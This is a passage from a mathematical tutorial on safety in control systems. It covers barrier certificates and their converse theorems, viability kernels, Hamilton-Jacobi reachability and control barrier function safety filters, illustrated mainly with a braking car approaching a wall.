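If the gradient of B is zero at the boundary, the rate of B is zero there even when a trajectory is leaving the safe set, as with (d − 2)³ and the car crossing the line. Konda and colleagues trace the simplest example to Prajna and Jadbabaie's 2004 paper on barrier certificates. In this example, dx/dt = −1, S is x ≥ 0 and B = x³. The trajectory from x = 0 leaves S immediately, but the rate of B is −3x², which is zero at x = 0.

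Nagumo's theorem rules this case out by requiring a nonzero gradient. The comparison argument has no such requirement, but it fails here because the comparison equation doesn't have a unique solution. In terms of B, the rate −3x² is −3|B|^(2/3), so the general condition dB/dt ≥ −μ(B) holds with equality at every x if μ(w) = 3|w|^(2/3). This μ satisfies μ(0) = 0, as required, but it is infinitely steep at zero and therefore not Lipschitz there. The comparison equation dw/dt = −μ(w) has both w = 0 and w = −t³ as solutions starting from zero. The argument guarantees only that B stays at or above the lowest solution, which is w = −t³, and B follows that solution exactly.

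Steepness matters because it determines how long w needs to fall from 0 to −ε, which is the integral of 1/μ between those values. For μ(w) = α|w| the integral is infinite, so w never leaves zero. A Lipschitz function with μ(0) = 0 is no steeper than some straight line, so its integral is also infinite. For 3|w|^(2/3) the integral is ε^(1/3), and w reaches −0.001 after 0.1 seconds.

The linear condition dB/dt ≥ −αB does reject the cube, because it would require 3x² ≤ αx³, which fails for every x between 0 and 3/α. With α = 100, for example, the violation occurs inside S, within 0.03 of the boundary.

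Many papers replace αB by α(B), where α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. This allows steep functions again, so it matters where the condition must hold. Konda and colleagues take α(w) = 3w^(2/3) for w ≥ 0 and −3|w|^(2/3) for w < 0. The cube then satisfies the condition at every state in S, so checking only S leads to the false conclusion that S is forward invariant. The condition fails just outside S. At x = −0.1, α(B) is negative, so B would have to rise at a rate of at least 0.03, but it falls at a rate of 0.03.

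For this reason, *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) requires the condition on an open set that contains S. If α is increasing, B must rise at every state just outside S. A trajectory therefore cannot leave S, because B would have to fall below zero while the trajectory passed only through states where B rises.

This repair requires more than safety. If dx/dt = x, no trajectory leaves the set S where x ≥ 0, but a state at −0.1 moves further from S. B = x therefore fails the condition outside S for every increasing α. Konda and colleagues cover this system with μ(w) = −w, which is Lipschitz but not increasing. Engineers may still want the stronger condition, because it makes the system return to S after a small error.

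### Barrier certificates

For many systems, B = V − θ fails all of these tests because S really is not forward invariant. The car from the earlier sections can be at d = 2 and still moving towards the wall. Yet the car may never get into such a state if it always starts far away and brakes in time. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore ask only about trajectories that begin in a given initial set X₀. With the sign reversed so that positive values are on the safe side, a barrier certificate is a differentiable function β such that

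- β(x) ≥ 0 at every state in X₀;
- β(x) < 0 at every state in C;
- ∇β(x) · f(x) > 0 at every state with β(x) = 0.

Suppose a trajectory from X₀ reached C. There would be a last moment before it reached C when β was zero. But β is rising at that moment, so it is positive just afterwards and must return to zero before the trajectory reaches C. This contradicts the assumption that the earlier moment was the last.

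The strict inequality in the third condition matters because ≥ at the zero level, which Liu points out the original paper used, lets through functions like the cube. The original paper also gives a safe alternative, requiring ∇β(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 at every state, so that β never falls along any trajectory. This is harder to satisfy, but the average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it, which makes a computer search much easier.

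As an example, let the car's policy be to brake at a rate equal to its speed, u = −v, and suppose that it starts at least 10 metres from the wall with a closing speed between 0 and 5 m/s. Distance and speed then both fall at the rate v, so d − v never changes. The car rolls to a stop after v metres. Let

β = d − v − c,

where c is any number from 2 to 5. At the start, d − v is at least 5, so β ≥ 0. In C, d is below 2 and v is not negative, so β < 0. The rate of β is zero at every state, which is enough for the alternative condition. The car is safe, although S itself is not forward invariant.

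The certified set, where β ≥ 0, can be much smaller than S. Some of the difference is unavoidable. A car 6 metres from the wall at 5 m/s is in S, but it will leave S before stopping 1 metre from the wall, so no certificate for this policy can include it. The rest depends on the certificate. A car parked 4 metres from the wall will stay there forever, yet the certificate with c = 5 excludes it (β = −1), while the one with c = 2 includes it (β = 2). A certificate has to cover X₀ and everything the system can reach from X₀, but it can leave out any other state.

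### When a safe system must have a certificate

If a certificate exists, the system is safe. A converse theorem goes in the other direction, from safety to the existence of a certificate.

In discrete time this is easy if any function is allowed. Let β be 0 at every state the system can reach from X₀ and −1 everywhere else. The next state after a reachable state is also reachable, so β never becomes negative along a trajectory from X₀. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) describes the existence of a discrete-time certificate as necessary and sufficient for safety. But we can write down this β only if we already know every reachable state, and then we could check directly whether any of them is catastrophic.

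In continuous time, β must be differentiable, and under the strict condition some safe systems, including the car, have no certificate. A car parked at 10 metres is in X₀, so β is at least zero there, and β is negative for a car parked at 1 metre. For a car parked somewhere in between, β is exactly zero. That car does not move, so the rate of change of β is also zero, and the strict condition fails.

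The safety of the parked cars is fragile. If a faulty brake lets the car creep forward at 1 millimetre per second, it gets from 10 metres to the 2-metre limit in a little over two hours. However small the creep, the car eventually crosses the line. Ratschan's *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) excludes such cases by requiring robust safety, which means that for some ε > 0, every path whose velocity stays within ε of f(x) also avoids C. Ratschan proved that a robustly safe system has a certificate if S is bounded and X₀ and C do not touch even at their edges. Earlier converse theorems, by Prajna and Rantzer and by Wisniewski and Sloth, needed more restrictive conditions.

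His construction starts with the set R of all states that these slightly perturbed paths can reach from X₀. For a state near the edge of R, he measures how long ago its unperturbed trajectory entered R, with a minus sign if it has yet to enter. This time increases at a rate of exactly 1 along the trajectory, and smoothing it gives β. Robustness is needed to make the time well defined. If a trajectory could touch the edge of R twice, a small push could carry the system from inside R to outside, which is impossible because R already contains every state that small pushes can reach.

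Liu noticed that Ratschan's proof seems to need a gap between R and C, which his assumptions do not directly provide. For instance, suppose x starts near 0 and changes at the rate −x plus a disturbance of at most 0.2. Then x can get arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reach it, so if C begins at exactly 0.2, the system avoids C but there is no gap. Liu assumes the gap and proves a stronger result. If the system tolerates disturbances up to δ, then for every smaller δ′ it has a certificate that remains valid under all disturbances up to δ′. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, removed the requirement that S be bounded and allowed several trajectories to start from the same state.

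A strict certificate provides some robustness to errors in the velocity. Suppose β rises at a rate of at least m everywhere on its zero level, and its gradient there has length at most G. A velocity error e changes the rate by at most G‖e‖, so errors smaller than m/G keep the rate positive. In an example from Kolathaya and Ames, x falls at the rate x and must stay at or below 2. With β = 2 − x, m is 2 and G is 1, so the system tolerates velocity errors below 2. A disturbance that pushes x upwards at the rate x² exceeds this tolerance, because it equals 4 at the boundary. With this disturbance, x grows without limit when it starts from 2.

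A converse theorem does not always require robustness. *Characterizing Safety* and *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) both use the system dx/dt = x as a test case, where S is the set of states x ≥ 0. Any constant push to the left, however weak, drives the state at 0 out of S, so the system, though safe, is not robustly safe. The 2024 paper's converse theorem still covers it. The paper also gives a safe set that none of its cases covers, in which every boundary point is an equilibrium. According to Maghenem and Karaki, a converse theorem that does not assume robustness needs extra assumptions about the trajectories or the sets, or a barrier function that changes with time.

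None of these theorems gives a practical way to find β. Ratschan builds it from a reachable set, but certificates were meant to save engineers from computing reachable sets. He also proved that the states reachable in some finite time are enough to build a robustly invariant set, but the theorem does not give that time in advance. He left the computation of certificates as an open question. Liu's version requires a function that decreases along every trajectory near R, which is usually just as hard to find.

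Liu also explains why the obvious candidate, V − θ, tends to fail as a certificate. People choose C to suit their purposes, so the zero level of V − θ lies wherever they put the limit. A certificate's zero level must lie where the system's motion never crosses it outwards, and there is no reason for the two to coincide. Failing to find a certificate, even after trying a hundred other functions, does not show whether the system is safe.

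## The viability kernel: states from which catastrophe can still be avoided

A barrier certificate applies to one fixed policy. When the actions are still open, we need to know whether any policy would keep the system in S. Aubin's viability kernel is the set of states for which at least one would:

Viab(S) = {x₀ in S : some trajectory from x₀ stays in S for every t ≥ 0}.

The kernel is the largest part of S that some policy can hold, meaning that under the policy, trajectories starting in that part never leave it. If a policy holds a set D inside S, every state in D has a trajectory that stays in S for ever, so D lies inside the kernel. The kernel can itself be held, because if a trajectory stays in S for ever, so does the rest of it from any later point, which puts that point in the kernel too. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), a paper on fisheries, describes the kernel as the union of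 all the sets that some policy can hold.

A system in S but outside the kernel cannot reach the kernel without first passing through C. If it could reach the kernel while staying in S, it could follow a safe trajectory from there, so its starting state would itself be in the kernel.

### Acceptable states that are already lost

The kernel divides all states into three classes:

- states in the kernel, from which some policy keeps the system in S for ever;
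- unviable states in S, which are acceptable now but lead to C under every policy;
- catastrophic states, which make up C.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses the term "unviability kernel" for the set of states outside the viability kernel. Control theorists also call this set the backward reachable tube of C.

For the car with d ≥ 2, full braking at 5 m/s² stops it after v²/10 metres. No policy can do better, because the closing speed after t seconds is at least v − 5t whatever the driver does. The kernel is therefore

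d − 2 ≥ v²/10 for v > 0, and d ≥ 2 for v ≤ 0.

At 20 m/s, the kernel begins 42 metres from the wall, and every distance from 2 metres up to 42 is unviable. The earlier car at 30 metres was in this range, so full braking could not keep it in S. If the driver had been coasting at 20 m/s, the last chance to brake in time would have come at 42 metres, 0.6 seconds before the car reached 30. B would still have been 40 then, so an alarm set to sound when B is small would have sounded far too late.

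At the edge of the kernel, the driver must brake as hard as possible, because the quantity d − 2 − v²/10 changes at the rate −v(1 + u/5), which is zero for u = −5 and negative for every gentler action. Away from the edge, inside the kernel, any action is acceptable for at least a short time. A regulation map lists, for each state, the actions that keep the system in the kernel.

S equals its kernel only if every state in S has an action that preserves safety. In discrete time, such an action keeps the next state in S, and the condition is also sufficient because the controller can keep choosing such actions. For the car, the continuous-time condition fails at d = 2 with any positive closing speed.

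The unviable part of S can be large. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) computes a kernel for miniature race cars that have to stay on a track. Only about 35% of the acceptable grid points are in the kernel. At the others, the car is on the track, but its speed and direction would take it off. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) finds unviable states in a model of a lake and the farms around it. From these states, even the most severe controls cannot prevent either the lake from becoming overloaded with nutrients or the farms from becoming unsustainable.

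### Removing states with no safe successor

In discrete time, a computer can find the kernel by elimination. It starts with K₀ = S, and in each round it keeps only the states from which some action leads to a state that is still in the set:

Kₖ₊₁ = {x in Kₖ : f(x, u) is in Kₖ for some action u}.

It stops when a round removes nothing.

Consider a simplified car whose distance m from its limit and speed v are whole numbers, with m from 0 to 6 and v from 0 to 3. In each step the car moves v units closer to the limit, and the driver then changes the speed by at most one, keeping it between 0 and 3. All 28 states are acceptable, and C consists of the states with m < 0. The table gives the round that removes each state, with K for those that remain.

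| Speed | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K | K | K | K | K | K | K |
| 1 | 1 | K | K | K | K | K | K |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | K | K | K | K |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | K |

The first round removes the six states whose next move crosses the limit. The second removes three more, including m = 4 with speed 3, because the car moves from there to m = 1 with a speed of at least 2, and the first round removed those states. The third round removes m = 5 with speed 3, and the fourth removes nothing. The 18 remaining states satisfy m ≥ v + (v − 1) + … + 1, which is the distance the car covers while braking by one unit per step.

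The round number is also the step on which the car crosses the limit if the driver delays this as long as possible. A car at m = 5 with speed 3 can brake to m = 2 and then m = 0, but crosses the limit on its third step. In general, Kₖ contains the states from which some policy keeps the system in S for the next k steps. Stopping the calculation early therefore gives a set that is too large and may include states that fail soon after step k. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* points out that any subset of S in which some policy can keep the system indefinitely must lie inside the kernel, so it gives an estimate that is never too large.

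The elimination has to start with all of S. If it starts with too few states, it can settle on a set smaller than the kernel, such as the empty set, which also passes through a round unchanged. Tsiokos (2026) notes in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* that on a finite state space the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are states, since every round before the last removes at least one.

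With infinitely many states, the process may never end, and some states that survive every round may not be in the kernel. Suppose a traveller must leave an oasis and can take any whole number of days' water, but can never refill. The traveller can survive for any number of days named in advance, so no round removes the oasis, but it is not in the kernel because any supply of water eventually runs out. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a paper on training neural networks to approximate the sets Kₖ from recorded data, proves that every state that survives all the rounds is in the kernel if S is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous. For such a state, the sets of actions leading into K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on are closed, bounded and nonempty, and each contains the next. Such sets always have a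 point in common, which is an action that works for every horizon. The proof does not apply to the traveller, whose choices are unbounded.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) removes state-action pairs as well as states, so its result also shows which actions are viable in each state. *A Learnable Safety Measure* uses the number of viable actions as a safety score. In the table's example, a car at m = 6 with speed 2 can brake or hold its speed, so it scores 2. With speed 3 it can only brake, so it scores 1.

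### Some policy, every policy and an adversary

A state belongs to the viability kernel if at least one policy keeps the system in S from then on. If nobody controls the system, or nobody can be trusted to control it well, we may instead want every possible trajectory from the state to stay in S. The states that meet this stronger condition form the invariance kernel.

The two kernels can differ completely. Suppose an operator can set the inflow of the earlier tank anywhere from 1 to 3 litres per second. The tank must hold at least 100 litres and loses 2% of its contents each second. An inflow of 3 keeps it in S from any level in S, so the viability kernel is all of S. An inflow of 1 lets the level fall towards 50 litres, so the invariance kernel is empty. If the inflow can only vary between 2 and 4, both kernels equal S because every allowed inflow keeps the tank in S. For the car, the invariance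 kernel is empty because a driver can always accelerate into the wall.

*Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) describes the two kernels for a finite network of states. A state is viable if it can reach a loop without leaving S, because an endless path through finitely many states must repeat one of them. A state is safe under every policy if all the states it can reach are in S. The second definition also allows paths that stop, so a machine that shuts down for good in an acceptable state can be safe on every path without being viable, unless the model gives the shutdown state a step back to itself.

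*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses the term "shelter" for states where the system can remain safe for ever without any management. A car parked 10 metres from the wall is in a shelter. A car rolling slowly towards the wall from 100 metres away is in the kernel but not in a shelter, because somebody has to brake.

An intermediate version of the kernel applies to systems with disturbances, where people choose the actions but not the disturbance. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines the robust viability kernel as the states from which a single strategy keeps an epidemic within its limits in every scenario considered. If ice can reduce the car's braking from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s² at any time, the robust kernel is d − 2 ≥ v²/6. At 10 m/s, the car then needs 16.7 metres beyond the 2-metre limit instead of 10.

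Whether catastrophe can be avoided can also depend on whether the controller sees the disturbance before acting. Suppose a weight must stay at position 0, and in each step the wind pushes it one unit left or right while a controller pushes it one unit in a direction of its choice. A controller that sees the current gust can cancel it and keep the weight at 0, but one that must act before the gust cannot guarantee this. Liniger and Lygeros distinguish the discriminating kernel, for which the controller knows the current disturbance, from the leadership kernel, for which it does not.

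They use the discriminating kernel to account for an error in their own calculation. A computer checks only grid points, but a real car is almost always between them, and a viable grid point does not guarantee that nearby states are viable. They therefore treat the car's offset from the grid point as a disturbance, which the controller can compute from the car's position. The resulting set guarantees a viable action throughout the cell around each of its grid points, and it approaches the true viability kernel as the grid becomes finer.

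Liniger and Lygeros simulated a car using a planner that only kept each short plan on the track, then using planners that also kept the car in a kernel. With a kernel, average lap times fell from 8.77 seconds to between 8.39 and 8.60, and the median planning time fell from 44 milliseconds to about one, because the planner had fewer trajectories to consider. The car was off the track in 10 of 10,000 time steps without a kernel and in 0 to 6 with one. A few violations were still possible because the guarantee applied to a simpler model of the car than the one used in the simulation.

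Treating other people as adversaries can make the safe region very small. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart, and treats one aircraft's controls as the disturbance. The calculation then protects against a pilot who is trying to bring the aircraft closer than that. *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy* (Leung, 2024) warns that overly conservative assumptions of this kind lead to impractical safety rules for autonomous vehicles.

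### The safety value function

The kernel gives a yes-or-no answer. The safety value function W also measures how good the best available future is:

W(x) = max over policies of the minimum over t ≥ 0 of B(x(t)).

For each policy, we find the lowest value of B along the trajectory, and W is the highest of these lowest values.

The kernel is the set where W ≥ 0. If x is in the kernel, some trajectory from x keeps B at zero or above forever, so W(x) ≥ 0. Conversely, if W(x) ≥ 0, a policy that achieves the maximum keeps B at zero or above, so x is in the kernel. The second step assumes that such a policy exists, which can fail in cases like the traveller's. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes such a function as the least conservative safety certificate, because its set contains every other safe set in which a controller can keep the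 system.

For the car,

W = d − 2 − max(v, 0)²/10.

If the car is parked or backing away, it can avoid getting any closer to the wall, so W equals the current B, d − 2. If it is approaching, full braking stops it v²/10 metres closer to the wall, and no policy can keep it further away, so W is d − 2 − v²/10. At 30 metres from the wall, B is 28 at any speed, but W is 18 if the car is approaching at 10 m/s and −12 if it is approaching at 20 m/s. The value −12 assumes that the car could continue through the wall, so only its sign is physically meaningful.

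W is never greater than B, because the minimum includes the present moment. The signs of W and B identify all three classes of state: W ≥ 0 in the kernel, W < 0 ≤ B at unviable states, and B < 0 in C.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi computation

In discrete time, a computer can find W by the same kind of repetition that finds the kernel. It starts with W₀ = B and calculates

Wₖ₊₁(x) = min{B(x), max over u of Wₖ(f(x, u))}.

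The lowest value over the next k + 1 steps is the smaller of the present value and the lowest value after the best next action. In the grid example, with B = m, the state m = 5 with speed 3 has the values 5, 2, 0 and −1 in successive rounds. The value becomes negative in round 3, when the elimination removed the state.

In continuous time, as the horizon grows without limit, the repetition leads to a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

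0 = min{B(x) − W(x), max over u of ∇W(x) · f(x, u)}.

At each state, neither term is negative and at least one is zero. If W < B, the worst moment is still to come, and the best action keeps W constant. If W = B, the present moment is the worst, and some action keeps W from falling. For the approaching car, B − W = v²/10 is positive, and full braking makes the second term −v + v = 0. For a car backing away, B = W and the second term is −v, which is positive because v is negative. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) gives the finite-horizon version, which also includes the rate at which W changes with the horizon. W can have corners where it has no gradient, so the theory uses a generalised solution called a viscosity solution.

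With a disturbance w, the second term becomes the maximum over u of the minimum over w. Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance respond instantly to the controller's action, so that the result covers the worst case. They also warn against checking only the end of the horizon. Without the wall, the car that starts at 30 metres and 20 m/s could brake, reverse and be back at 30 metres after 8 seconds. It would pass a check then, even though it was 12 metres beyond its limit after 4 seconds.

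The usual method stores W at every point of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) considers a grid with 101 points along each axis. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion, which would take up several terabytes. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 variables, one position and one speed for each joint, and would need about 10²⁸ points. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables.

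Even within that limit, the grid may be too coarse to use. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a calculation that took over 115 hours for a vehicle with six state variables, even on a deliberately coarse grid. The resulting controller crashed the vehicle before it completed three laps, because the values interpolated between grid points were too inaccurate.

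Replacing the grid with random samples does not remove the problem in general. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of sampled trajectories that grows exponentially with both the number of state variables and the time horizon to recover a reachable set to a given accuracy. According to Bansal and colleagues, however, some large problems have a structure that allows them to be split into several small ones, and for some linear systems W can be calculated at a single state without a grid.

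### Tracing the edge of survival

When the dynamics are fixed, we can find the edge of the surviving region directly. McShaffrey and Beer start with what they call mortality points, which are points on the boundary of S where the velocity runs along the boundary and from which the system survives. Running the dynamics backwards from these points traces a curve or surface, the mortality manifold, that separates the starting states that survive from those that die.

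The method gives the car's kernel if the policy is to brake fully until the car stops. The car's state moves along the boundary d = 2 only when v = 0. The car's speed s seconds before that point was 5s and its distance was 2 + 2.5s², so d − 2 = v²/10. This curve is the edge of the kernel because full braking is the best policy. A driver who always braked more gently would stop in time from fewer states, and the resulting curve would lie inside the kernel.

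McShaffrey and Beer simulated a million starting states in one slice of a model of a moving cell. The mortality manifolds revealed two thin regions that the simulation had missed, where the cell is doomed even though it survives from neighboring states.

McShaffrey and Beer also studied two cells that affect each other's chemistry. Each dies if the concentration of its key molecule falls below 0.1 or rises above 10. The cells can survive indefinitely together, but the first dies alone unless it is exactly at a balance point that the slightest disturbance upsets. The second can survive alone if its concentration is above 3.15 when the first dies. McShaffrey and Beer trace that value backwards in time from the first cell's death to find which joint starting states lead to the second cell's survival. The number of combinations of living and dead cells doubles with each added cell, so 30 cells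 would have more than a billion combinations.

### When failure can be reversed

In these cell models C is absorbing, so no trajectory leaves it. A dead cell disappears from the model and cannot return. In other systems, recovery from C is possible. The definition of the kernel is the same in both cases, because it excludes any trajectory that enters C, even for a moment. If recovery is possible, we may also want to know which states allow it.

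Suppose the car can recover from crossing its 2-metre limit but not from hitting the wall. At 20 m/s, a car 41 metres away can stop 1 metre from the wall and back out again. At the same speed, a car 30 metres away will hit the wall. Both states are outside the kernel and have negative W, but only the first is recoverable.

The ageing model of Zhavoronkov and Mishra makes room for recovery. Its safe set S contains the states in which every bodily function is at or above its threshold. Its "kernel" is

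The set contains every initial state x₀ for which some safe treatment keeps x(t) in S from some entry time tₑ, between 0 and T, through time T.

Zhavoronkov and Mishra's set includes patients who are below a threshold now but whom treatment can restore. Aubin's kernel never includes such states, because it always lies within S. Zhavoronkov and Mishra acknowledge the difference and call their set a "reach-avoid" generalisation, meaning the system must reach a target while avoiding something worse. In their model, safe treatments must keep the risk of entering a forbidden region, such as one with cancerous growth, below a chosen level.

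They also replace "for ever" with a finite horizon T. Some such limit is necessary because everyone dies eventually, so Aubin's kernel for a human life would be empty. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), following Aubin, calls a set whose kernel is empty a repeller. But the definition is much weaker than it looks, because it allows tₑ to equal T. It is satisfied whenever some safe treatment puts the patient in S at the single moment T, even if the patient was below a threshold at every earlier time. Requiring tₑ to be at least a year before T, for example, would ensure that the recovery lasted.

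Zhavoronkov and Mishra also state that S lies inside their kernel, but their argument covers only states that treatment can maintain or restore. A patient who functions well today is in S, but is outside their kernel if an untreatable disease will cause permanent failure before T.

A reach-avoid value function can separate the two kinds of failure. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* uses one function, l, that is non-negative in the target and another, g, that is non-negative where the system must remain on the way. For each policy and each moment s, it takes the smaller of l at s and the lowest g up to s. The value is the maximum of this quantity over all policies and moments. For the car, l = d − 2 and g = d. Both cars start in S and so are already in the target, and their values are 39 and 28 because the function ignores what happens after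 the target is reached. To require that the car also be able to stay in S afterwards, we can replace l with W. The value is then 1 for the car that starts at 41 metres, which comes within 1 metre of the wall before backing out, and −10 for the one that starts at 30 metres, which could not stop until it was 10 metres beyond the wall.

Whether a failure is reversible can depend on the available actions. Zhavoronkov and Mishra define an absorbing boundary relative to a list of treatments, so a new treatment can move it. Insulin pumps and dialysis, for example, can compensate for functions the body cannot recover. They also define a biological deadline, the last time at which a return to S is still sufficiently likely to be possible.

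A five-variable model of an ageing mouse liver illustrates the deadline, with 300 simulations for each age at which treatment starts. The chance of recovery falls with age, and after a marked point no permitted treatment plan is supposed to work. But the simulations test only one plan, which first clears worn-out cells and then partially resets the gene regulation of those that remain. If this plan succeeds from a given state, recovery is possible from that state, but if it fails, another plan might still work. In a separate comparison in the same model, reversing the order of the two treatments changed the final score for gene regulation from 0.72 to 0.61.

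## Control barrier functions: choosing actions that stay safe

The safety value function W identifies every state from which some policy avoids catastrophe, but the grid used to compute it becomes too large beyond about six state variables. A control barrier function h is an alternative that takes less computation. An engineer proposes a set of states {h ≥ 0} inside S and checks that, at each state in the set, some allowed action keeps h from falling too fast. The controller can then choose a safe action using only the current state, without predicting the trajectory.

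### The definition and the main theorem

Most of the theory assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly, as it does for the car:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

A continuously differentiable function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in some region containing {h ≥ 0}, at least one allowed action u makes

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is the same inequality that kept B from falling below zero under a fixed policy, but here at least one available action must satisfy it. The function α is again continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. Engineers often choose α(h) to be a constant multiple of h, written αh.

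Suppose the gradient of h is nonzero wherever h = 0, and a controller picks an action that satisfies the inequality in every state. The main theorem is that if the controller is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its action changes at a limited rate as the state changes, then {h ≥ 0} is forward invariant. This follows from Nagumo's theorem, which applies because choosing a controller fixes the dynamics.

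Ames and colleagues require the inequality to hold on a region that extends beyond {h ≥ 0}, while Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, require it only on the set itself. If the inequality holds on the larger region, the system also returns to the set after a small error.

The continuity assumption is easy to overlook, but a function can pass the test at every state even when no continuous controller keeps the system safe. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) describes a point on a line that can only move left or right at unit speed and has to stay between −1 and 1. The function h = 1 − x² passes the test at every state, because the point can always move towards the centre. But a continuous controller cannot jump between the two velocities, so it must always move the point in the same direction, which eventually takes it out of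 the interval.

Ames and colleagues also state a converse: if S is closed and bounded, the gradient of its defining function is nonzero on the boundary, and some controller keeps the system in S whenever it starts there, then that function is a control barrier function on S. The condition is therefore no stricter than necessary for such sets.

### Why the margin itself usually fails

The function that defines the car's constraint, B = d − 2, is not a valid barrier. Its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the action, so no action satisfies the inequality when the car is at d = 2 and still approaching. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that the function defining a constraint is generally not a valid barrier.

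A function that includes the stopping distance does work:

h = d − 2 − max(v, 0)²/10.

This is the car's W, which changes at the rate −v(1 + u/5) when the car is approaching the wall. Its gradient is continuous and never zero. Full braking holds h constant, which satisfies the inequality whenever h ≥ 0. When the car is parked or backing away, h cannot fall at that instant. So h is a control barrier function on {h ≥ 0}. It is not one on any larger region, because full braking outside the set only keeps h from falling further.

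### Changing the proposed action as little as possible

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. If k is the proposed action, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − k‖² over u, subject to ∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities. The only unknown is u, because the state is known when the filter runs. Computers can solve small quadratic programs quickly enough to do so at every step, even for machines with many state variables.

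For the approaching car, rearranging the inequality gives

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

Take d = 62, v = 20 and α = 0.5 per second. Then h = 60 − 40 = 20 and αh = 10, so u ≤ 5(0.5 − 1) = −2.5. If the driver is coasting, the car brakes at 2.5 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² already satisfies the constraint, so a driver doing that keeps the same braking.

With one constraint and no action limits, the program has an explicit solution. Let s = ∇h · (f + gk) + αh be the slack, and let b = ∇h · g be the effect of the action on h's rate of change. If s ≥ 0, the filter passes k unchanged. Otherwise it adds −sb/‖b‖² to k, the smallest change that makes the slack zero. For the coasting car, s = −20 + 10 = −10 and b = −20/5 = −4, so the change is 10 × (−4)/16 = −2.5.

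The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. At the same state, α = 1 would let the driver coast and α = 2 would allow full acceleration. The filter starts braking a car coasting at 20 m/s when αh falls to v, which happens 40 metres before the edge of the kernel for α = 0.5 and 10 metres before it for α = 2. At the edge, h = 0 and the filter requires full braking whatever α is. Hirsch and colleagues regard this gradual approach as the real advantage of control barrier functions, since Nagumo's theorem is enough to show that a system can stay in a set.

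Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) prove in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that the filter's action is locally Lipschitz if b is never zero and there are no action limits. In the car example, b is zero when the car is parked at d = 2. Because h is also zero there, the inequality holds for every action, including full acceleration. If a computer applies full acceleration for a tenth of a second, the car ends up 2.5 centimetres over the limit, travelling at 0.5 m/s. A controller whose action varied continuously with the state would have to brake fully there, because it brakes fully at every nearby state on the edge of the set, and the car would back away.

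Filters can also include a goal. In adaptive cruise control, the car should reach the speed set by the driver but must not get too close to the car ahead. Xu and colleagues express the target speed as a second inequality, which the program can violate with a penalty, but it must always satisfy the safety inequality. The car then slows behind a lorry and speeds up again when the lorry leaves the lane.

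Safety does not guarantee progress towards the goal. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* describes robots that stop in front of an obstacle when they approach it head-on under a filter based only on the obstacle's shape. To fix this, the paper defines h as the lowest margin along the path that the robot's existing policy would follow. The resulting filter does not change the policy's actions if that path is clear, even when the path passes close to the obstacle.

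### Relative degree and high-order barriers

The relative degree of a constraint is the number of times we have to differentiate it before the action appears. A speed limit on the car has relative degree one, because the action changes the speed directly. The distance limit has relative degree two, since dB/dt = −v and d²B/dt² = −u. Most limits on the position of a machine driven by forces also have relative degree two.

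Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle such limits with a chain of functions. For relative degree two, the chain is

ψ₀ = B,
ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀),
ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁).

The action appears in ψ₂, and the filter requires ψ₂ ≥ 0. By the comparison argument, ψ₁ then stays non-negative if it starts non-negative. ψ₁ ≥ 0 means dB/dt ≥ −α₁(B), so B also stays non-negative by the same argument.

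The guarantee covers only states where both B and ψ₁ are non-negative. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes this point for chains of any length. A car at d = 2 that is still approaching has ψ₁ < 0 for every choice of α₁.

With α₁(B) = 0.1B, the extra requirement is v ≤ 0.1(d − 2), which keeps the car at least ten seconds from its limit at its current speed. At 20 m/s, the car must be at least 202 metres away to meet this requirement, but only 42 metres away to be in the kernel. A car 100 metres away at that speed could stop with 58 metres to spare, but it is outside the protected set.

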